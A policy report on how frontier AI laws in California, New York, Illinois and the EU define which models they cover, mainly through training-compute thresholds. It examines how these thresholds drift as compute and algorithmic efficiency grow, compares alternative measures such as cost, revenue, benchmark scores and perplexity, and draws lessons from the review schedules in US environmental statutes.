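# Keeping the coverage definitions of frontier AI laws current: what environmental statutes show

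## What a coverage definition does and how it goes out of date

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law contains a coverage definition, which specifies the models, companies or activities its duties apply to. By August 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all enacted such laws, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado recounts in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). All four set a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the three states and 10^25 in the EU.

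A numerical threshold in a coverage definition goes out of date as the technology changes. The US Congress has faced a similar problem in environmental law. Since 1970 it has ordered agencies to write technical standards and, in many cases, to review them on a schedule, and the results are on record.

A law could in principle regulate "frontier models" without setting a numerical threshold. But whether a model is at the frontier depends on how it compares with other models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, uses the term for the most advanced models at a given time, a group that changes as developers release new ones; he counted seven in May 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, if a statute leaves such a term undefined, cautious companies comply with rules that don't apply to them, others break the law without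 knowing it, and courts end up deciding who was covered. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a decision-maker with no technical training should be able to tell from a definition's text alone whether something falls under it, which is a demanding test.

### One company, before training starts

An imaginary company plans to train a language model with 500 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) on 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before it commits the money, its lawyers want to know whether frontier AI laws will apply.

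They need the model's training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP here measures a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, that chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, about ten thousand such chips would take a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

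The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the model's design. For many large language models, compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. If the company runs 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 94 days at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the total is the same.

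The lawyers then compare the estimate with the compute threshold, the training-compute figure above which a law treats a model as covered. The estimate for the planned model is twelve times the EU's threshold but only a fifth above California's. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent, and if the true figure were 30 percent below this estimate, the model would fall under California's threshold. But California also counts the compute that the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes, so a model that starts just below the threshold can cross it afterwards.

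A company has to work out whether it is covered before its model exists. The definition of "frontier developer" in California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), includes anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects it to estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins.

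Legislators chose compute in large part because developers budget for it before training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can test what a model can do only after training it, and can count users only after releasing it. A rule about how to conduct a training run is hard to apply to a company that learns afterwards that the rule applied.

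### A proxy for a proxy

Legislators count the arithmetic operations used to train a model as a proxy for its capability, which is in turn a proxy for its risk. Heim and Koessler explain the connection with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting data. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more, which makes its failures more harmful.

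The links between compute and capability and between capability and risk can both weaken. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Some models also use a great deal of compute for one narrow task, such as the Commission's guidelines' example of a system that only transcribes speech. The risk from a given capability depends heavily on what other people do. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if people patch them quickly, and more dangerous if more people become willing to exploit them.

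How far regulators can rely on a compute threshold therefore depends on what they use it for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects compute as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is an even less direct measure of risk than capability is. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available measure for an initial filter that identifies which models regulators should look at more closely. These positions are compatible, and the California report takes much the same view. An initial filter can be wrong in some cases, but it has to be roughly right, because a company that falls below the threshold may owe the regulator nothing, not even the information that would reveal the mistake.

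A coverage definition can be over-inclusive, covering models the law was not aimed at, or under-inclusive, missing models it was aimed at. Maldonado calls the result of over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose products pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. A fixed numerical threshold can produce both errors at once if cheap, harmless models come to exceed it while developers learn to build dangerous models that fall below it.

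The metric in a coverage definition can become outdated along with the threshold. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the metric became obsolete too, and for several years, according to *Legal Considerations*, the controls were "ineffective at best". Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI legislators should likewise provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

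### Who can change the number

Changing a number in a statute requires the legislature to pass another statute, whereas an agency can change a number in a regulation, a binding rule it issues under powers the legislature has given it, by revising the rule. Legislation is slower and gives opponents more chances to block it. But it has more democratic legitimacy and is better protected in court, since some legal challenges that could overturn an agency's rule don't work against a statute.

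Many laws combine the two. Congress sets an outer boundary, and an agency fills in the detail through a delegated standard. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide statute, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. California's legislators considered a similar delegation in SB 53 but decided against it. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

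A US federal agency that wants to change a regulation normally goes through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes the proposed change, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect 30 to 60 days later. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier collected agencies' estimates of how long rulemaking takes, which ranged from six months to more than four years; the Food and Drug Administration estimated its own average at three and a half years. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", such as an emergency, and Congress can write a faster procedure into the statute.

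The EU's main counterpart is the delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can pass a law that lets the European Commission amend specified parts of it. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. An executive body can therefore change a number in the statute itself, as it would in a regulation. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the EU's compute threshold, and the Commission's *General FAQ* treats its use as an obligation whenever technological developments make a change necessary.

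Guidance is even quicker to issue. The Commission's guidelines contain a separate figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission opened a consultation on the guidelines in April 2025, changed the proposed figure after hearing from outsiders and experts, and published the final text by mid-July. But the guidelines do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice can read the Act differently.

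### Two meanings of "current"

An agency with the power to move the threshold, and the staff to do it every few months, still has to know whether to raise or lower it. People who want a definition to keep up with the technology can mean either of two things, which conflict before long.

Lawmakers may want the law to keep covering only the few most advanced developers, an aim this report calls tracking the leaders. Nobody has yet mapped the abilities of the newest models, and a regulator can supervise a small group without burdening everyone else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. As leading developers train with more compute, a compute threshold has to rise to keep tracking them. If it stays where it is, it will cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier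 AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Lawmakers may instead want the law to keep covering every model above a fixed level of danger, whoever builds it and however many there are. We call this holding a danger line. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon stays dangerous even after better models appear. As efficiency improves, developers can reach the same level of danger with less compute, so the compute threshold has to fall to keep covering these models.

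A threshold that tracks the largest training run quickly diverges from one that tracks the danger line. This rough calculation assumes that the largest run and the danger line both start at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the lowest of those estimates, after two years the first threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the second about 1.1 × 10^25, a difference of a factor of 144.

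Legislators drafting SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, first worried about covering too few models and later about covering too many. The May 2024 version covered models trained with either more than 10^26 operations or enough compute to match what such a model could do in 2024. Because the second test fixed a capability level, it would have covered increasingly cheap models. After companies and others objected, the final version dropped that test and required both the compute figure and a training cost above $100 million, so that cheap models would be excluded even if they used a great deal of compute.

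SB 53, which became law the following year, includes both aims in its findings. The legislature wanted a law that tracks the frontier and spares smaller companies behind it. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that to future legislation. The EU's provision is harder to interpret. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, which suggests lowering it, but amendments are meant to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising it. The Commission has since said that it does not take the Act to refer to a fixed level of capability, which favors tracking the leaders.

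Tying the threshold to a fixed level of danger also has problems. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains set only the maximum speed at which the threshold might need to fall. If defenses improve, it could fall more slowly or even rise. Each cut brings in startups and academic groups with little capacity to comply, and gives the regulator more developers to monitor. *The Closing Window* argues that no compute threshold would be workable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. Tracking the leaders avoids that problem by accepting from the start that some dangerous models will not be covered.

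### The comparison with environmental law

Environmental regulators have long worked with numbers that depend on changing technology and science. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its later amendments, the Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits on common air pollutants and must review them every five years. Other environmental statutes also set review dates for their technical standards. Frontier AI laws have almost no track record, but environmental statutes have been through more than fifty years of missed deadlines, lawsuits, budget fights and changes of administration, so we can check how their mechanisms worked in practice.

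The comparison has two serious limits. First, most environmental revisions change how strict a rule is, not whom it covers. When the agency tightens the emission limit for a type of power plant, the plants already covered have to do more. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 instead brings in companies that had no duties, and leaves the duties of companies already above the old threshold unchanged. Second, the old emission limit still restrains polluters while a review of its strictness is late, but a developer wrongly left out of a coverage definition may face no restraint at all until the definition is revised.

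Environmental law has coverage definitions too. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI thresholds to those of a Clean Air Act program that requires permits for facilities that emit, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in some industries and 250 tons in the rest. The history of thresholds like these is more directly relevant to AI than the much larger history of emission limits.

The other limit is that AI changes over months, whereas pollution control changes over years, partly because power plants and factories run for decades. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators examine a compute threshold at least every couple of months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest training run would grow about a thousandfold in the five years between reviews of an air quality standard. A review interval that works for soot could therefore be useless for AI, even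 if the agency met every deadline. The environmental record is a better guide to how agencies and courts behave under a review schedule than to how often reviews should happen.

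## What the definition measures and how each measure drifts

How often a coverage definition needs revising depends on what it measures. A threshold in dollars and a threshold in FLOP can cover the same companies when a law passes and different ones two years later, because chip prices, budgets and training methods change at different speeds. Legislators have used or considered training compute, training cost, company revenue, research and development spending, capability scores and lists of dangerous traits as measures.

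### What counts as training compute

Developers and governments have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, although it looks like the most exact of these measures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that published estimates usually count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They leave out trial runs and the later stages, called post-training, that turn the raw model into a useful product. The EU AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so the same model can have different totals under different laws.

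In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because they estimated that fine-tuning used about 1 percent as much in most cases. Developers have since moved much of their effort into post-training, so that advice is now dated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *AI software progress* that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

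Regulators also have little means of checking the totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on figures that developers report about themselves. Cloud companies' billing data is the nearest thing to an independent check. It shows which chips a customer rented and for how long, but it doesn't cover a developer's own data centers, and no single cloud company can see all of a run that a developer splits among several. Software that looks at power use and network traffic can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on a customer who disguises the work. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

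Self-reporting may work well enough for a few famous companies, but it is weaker for companies near the threshold, which have the most to gain from a low estimate. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy can fail when companies alone decide whether it applies to them. Compute still has one large advantage as a measure, which is that a developer can estimate it before training begins.

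### Falling requirements and growing runs

Suppose a developer today needs T0 operations to reach some capability. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years a developer needs only

T0 / g^t

operations to reach the same capability. A threshold that holds a danger line has to fall at that rate. Meanwhile, if the largest training runs grow by a factor r each year, a threshold that keeps covering the same few developers has to rise to

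T0 × r^t.

The growth rate is the better known of the two. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts r at 5 for leading language models since 2020. To keep pace for three years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to rise 125-fold, to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP. At the older estimate of fourfold growth a year, it would have to rise 64-fold.

Estimates of g vary widely. For some years researchers seemed to agree on a figure near 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, cites three estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of open models that found about threefold. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published the same month, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the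 true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only about 1.6-fold a year if the training data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for recent years.

The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

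| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | The older consensus | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 8.0 × 10^20 |

In the top row, training a model with the capability still takes more compute than the EU's threshold. In the bottom row, a single Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed could do the training in about a month. Two regulators targeting the same level of danger, each using a credible estimate, could set thresholds that differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

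The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes g directly. One method is to choose a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through those models. The line often rests on only a few points, since developers rarely publish their training compute and capability tests go out of use quickly. Ho mentions two results from this method, 30,000-fold and more than 200-million-fold a year, and treats both as outliers. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its high result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When later models matched them with far less compute, part of the apparent progress was only a correction of that inefficiency.

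That objection is a fair criticism of the estimate, but a legislature could make the same mistake with a threshold. If it sets the threshold at the compute used for the first model to show some dangerous ability, and that model used more compute than it needed, competitors will match the ability with less compute than the threshold sooner than the general rate of progress suggests.

Another approach is to rerun old and new training methods side by side. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold of that gain in small experiments. Much of the rest seems to come from a few inventions whose benefit grows with the size of the run. Ho describes one of their comparisons, in which a modern transformer (the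 design behind today's language models) was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Ho also thinks better training data accounts for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

If efficiency gains do depend on scale, the formula overstates how far the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. It applies a rate estimated largely from big training runs to smaller and smaller ones, where the gains are smaller. The bottom rows of the table would therefore be less reliable than the top ones. A fixed threshold would still become outdated, since even a twofold gain each year cuts the compute requirement by seven-eighths in three years.

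The largest known training run has recently grown much more slowly than fivefold a year. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record roughly tenfold in that time. Developers may have carried out bigger runs without disclosing them, in which case regulators can't see the quantity they need to track the leaders. Or they may have spent their additional compute on other things, which would make final training runs a poorer guide to who the leaders are.

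### Counting the models above a threshold

Regulators also need to know how many models a given threshold covers. Epoch AI has produced the most thorough public count. Its researchers examined recent releases from the companies with the most hardware, then searched benchmark leaderboards and a large library of downloadable models for others. They calculated training compute where a developer had published either the size of its model and training data or the hardware it used and for how long. By mid-2025 they had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that they thought were below it but couldn't rule out.

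For many of the 33, the developer had published too little to calculate compute directly, so the researchers estimated it from test scores. They checked this method on models whose compute they knew and found it wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent from developers. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. The researchers' range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders, including a regulator with only public information, couldn't tell whether it met the American states' threshold.

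Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. The researchers assumed that the sizes of other models' training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they had been since 2010, and drew random samples from that distribution to project how many models would exceed each threshold. Their median projection for models above 10^26 FLOP was 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure could range from 61 to 528, depending on investment and how many companies compete at the frontier.

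These counts include only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, so the total will be higher once a threshold is far below the largest training runs. When this was already true of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch's researchers knew of at least 324 models above it and considered only 156 of them notable. They also count a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a law that treated each version separately would cover more.

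The projection dates from May 2025 and assumes that the largest runs grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend that Epoch reported in November 2026. The slower growth in the largest *known* run would imply lower counts, at least for a while. Kumar and Manning, using much of the same data, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The count rises in all of these scenarios, which matters more than the exact numbers. By 2030, in the median scenario, a 10^26 model would be average among notable models. Raising the threshold once would not help for long, because in the same projection models start to cross 10^27 about a year after they start to cross 10^26, and more than 100 have done so by 2030.

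### Distillation and compute spent on answers

A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run by starting from somebody else's model. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large number of answers from a strong model. The smaller model acquires part of the strong model's ability.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 97.3 percent, and a version distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 percent. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold of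 10^26. Training the base model takes additional compute, but that can also stay far below the threshold.

Distilled models lose more performance on harder and broader tests. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, while its distilled versions scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Ho, who also wrote that essay, guesses with low confidence that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow ability. Lawmakers concerned about catastrophic misuse should worry about the narrow case, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need a model that is good at unrelated subjects.

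Legislators have found it hard to cover distilled models, which are trained on a frontier model's answers. New York's RAISE Act expressly covered them at first, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Covering every distilled model would bring in many small projects, and regulators would have trouble proving where a model's training data came from.

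A model can become more capable by using more compute each time it answers a question, and this doesn't add to the training total. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it replies, and a developer can have a model try many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model uses more compute while answering. None of the EU, US and UK thresholds surveyed in the paper counts the compute used for answering.

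A legislature couldn't simply add the compute used to answer questions to the total. Users, not developers, largely determine that amount, and they do so after release. The sum also grows with a model's popularity, so a model that answers simple questions for hundreds of millions of people may use far more compute than a dangerous one that a few specialists run. The compute used on a single hard problem is what matters for capability, and it has no natural upper limit.

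### Training cost

A threshold in dollars appeals to legislators who want to spare small companies. SB 1047 ended up with a cost floor of $100 million, and the RAISE Act had a similar one until the March 2026 amendments removed it. A developer knows its budget before training, and an auditor can check invoices. The accounting is harder for a company that owns its chips, since it has to decide how much of their price to assign to one training run.

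Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a fixed dollar threshold rises in FLOP terms as compute gets cheaper. Epoch's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 49 percent a year, so $100 million buys 3.3 times as much compute after three years. But spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with it would have to rise from $100 million to $4.3 billion in those three years.

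The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls both because algorithms improve and because compute gets cheaper. If compute per dollar rises 49 percent a year and algorithmic efficiency rises by Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $30,000 in three years. At the low end of his range, it would cost under $4 million. Dangerous models therefore fall below a cost floor sooner than they fall below a compute threshold that initially covers the same models.

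A frontier AI law with a $100 million floor on training cost would already have missed some models near the frontier. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, yet Bommasani and colleagues, advising California's governor, named it among the frontier models of March 2025.

### Triggers based on the company

Legislators could instead cover everything a developer builds once the developer passes a certain size. SB 53 already uses this approach for its strictest rules, which apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

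One argument for company-based triggers is that they can cover work that a threshold for a single training run misses. According to Epoch AI, developers use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Those experiments can be risky, and so can a model that the company uses internally and never sells. Many duties in frontier AI laws also concern the organization more than any one model. Sexton mentions whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and it would make little sense for a company to protect employees while they work on one model and stop when they move to a smaller one. A covered company also can't escape its duties by distilling its large model into a small one. If the trigger is based on last year's accounts, the company knows whether it is covered before it plans this year's training.

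Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company thresholds. Small companies can build influential and potentially dangerous models, as DeepSeek showed, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees. A revenue test can also cover a bank or a carmaker that is only trying out AI. Adding a compute requirement, as SB 53 does, excludes those companies, but the combined test still misses a startup that has billions from investors and almost no sales.

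Spending on AI research and development is a better candidate than revenue, because it excludes the carmaker's main business and covers the startup. Bommasani and colleagues' warning about customary measures that take no account of how the AI industry works doesn't apply to it. But it would still miss a company that builds a capable model on a small budget. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivaled on some tests. A spending threshold high enough to exclude ordinary startups might also exclude another company as efficient as DeepSeek.

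Auditors can verify spending better than FLOP, since companies already keep accounts and face some legal risk if they falsify them. It is harder to decide which spending counts as research. Developers use the same chips to run experiments and to serve customers, so a company close to the threshold could move costs from one category to the other.

These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing bill, which covers more than research, was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that pace the company would spend about $40 billion in a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A spending threshold set at Anthropic's 2023 level would now cover companies that spend about a ninetieth as much as Anthropic. Revenue also grows quickly. In 2025 Epoch's researchers observed it growing about threefold a year, and at that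 rate a company with $60 million in sales would pass SB 53's revenue threshold within two years.

Measuring company size has an advantage for a law meant to cover the leading developers, because there is less to track. A company may release ten versions of a model in a year, but its size is one number, and the largest spenders are well known. Company size is close to useless for a law meant to cover models above a set level of danger, because it has no fixed relation to what a company's models can do.

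### Capability scores

A law could also define coverage by what models can do. A capability score counts correct answers or completed tasks on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning all raise the score, so lawmakers don't need to lower a capability threshold as efficiency improves. Outsiders can repeat the test if they have access to the model.

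Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. When researchers published MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A statute with a threshold of 85 percent on MMLU would now cover many ordinary models, while a threshold of 95 percent would cover none, however capable they became.

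An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer than a single benchmark, because its maintainers can add harder tests as models master the easy ones. On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress became 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a threshold on the index would have needed revising about twice as often after that to keep up with the leading models.

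Scores are also less exact than they appear. Epoch's error range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about half a year of progress at the current rate. A single score combines skills that a legislature may care about separately. GPT-6 Astra leads the index overall but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, and neither score specifically measures capabilities related to biological weapons.

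A more serious weakness is that developers learn the score only after training. They can also influence it. Some train their models to do well on particular tests, while a company that wants to stay below a legal threshold has an incentive to test its model carelessly. Heim and Koessler would use capability scores only after the initial filter, to decide which duties a covered model needs. They take the same view of "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the efficiency of the methods used. In principle, effective compute would correct for algorithmic progress, but somebody has to estimate the efficiency, and the estimates of g show how unreliable such estimates can be.

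### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure between compute and capability. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

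In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. The essay included some of OpenAI's internal measurements. On computer code that OpenAI keeps out of its training data, its models' loss fell from about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. A week after the essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits, measured by perplexity, to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

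The proposal was for a ceiling on capability, but a coverage definition could use the same measure. Unlike compute, loss keeps up with progress in pre-training without anyone having to estimate g, because a model pre-trained more efficiently predicts better for the same compute and so has a lower loss. Developers can also forecast loss before a run, since scaling laws relate it to compute. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one metric among several.

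Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his company's figures and two main objections, summarized in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). First, each company measures loss on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Second, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to put more into reinforcement learning, a part of post-training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. His evidence is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and all the differences between them arose after pre-training.

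A regulator could probably deal with the first objection by running every company's model on a secret test set, though it would have to replace the set whenever the contents leaked. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The second objection is more serious, because it concerns what perplexity measures. A coverage definition based on perplexity would have treated o1 as no more advanced than GPT-4o, just as reasoning models were starting to speed up capability gains. Pre-training compute misses those gains too, so perplexity corrects one source of drift but not this newer one.

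### Lists of dangerous traits

A legislature can describe the dangerous abilities in words instead of using a score. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, did this alongside its compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes the order's description of models that could substantially help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

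Such a list covers the traits that concern the legislature, and improvements in algorithms don't make it obsolete. But a developer can't know before training whether a model will have a listed trait, and afterwards the answer depends on judgment, for example about how much help to a non-expert is "substantial". A company's evaluators and a government's may disagree, and a court would have to choose between them.

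A trait list also tends to cover more systems over time. Legislators list abilities that seem alarming because few or no existing models have them, and later models gain those abilities through ordinary progress. When the executive order referred to cyberattacks in 2023, the danger was still in the future. By May 2026, Sexton reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because the models were so good at attacking and defending computer systems.

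The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI. It would also outlaw systems with any listed "precursor" trait, so that developers would have to stop well before superintelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

Whether that counts as a failure of the list depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. If models that can carry out cyberattacks only have to undergo testing and reporting, then a law that sets its threshold at a fixed level of danger is working as intended when it covers today's models. Under a ban, however, the coverage definition decides which products are illegal, so a trait meant as an early warning makes ordinary tools unlawful once they acquire it. A trait such as "helps to build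 other AI systems" would be especially hard to keep from covering ordinary tools. Sexton notes that AI wrote nearly all the code of Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex, which people use for everyday office work and programming.

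## How current frontier AI laws provide for their own revision

All of these measures go out of date, so a frontier AI law also needs an updating clause that specifies who can change the definition, on what criteria, how often, and which definition applies if nobody acts. Lawmakers have tried several kinds of updating clause since 2023. As of August 2026, no agency had used one to change a compute threshold in force.

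### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests to the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models were covered by setting technical conditions, and to update those conditions regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary set those conditions, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

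This clause gave the Secretary wide discretion, since the conditions didn't have to involve compute and the order set neither criteria nor a deadline. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure of 10^26. It hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the placeholder applied for all of the roughly fifteen months the order was in force.

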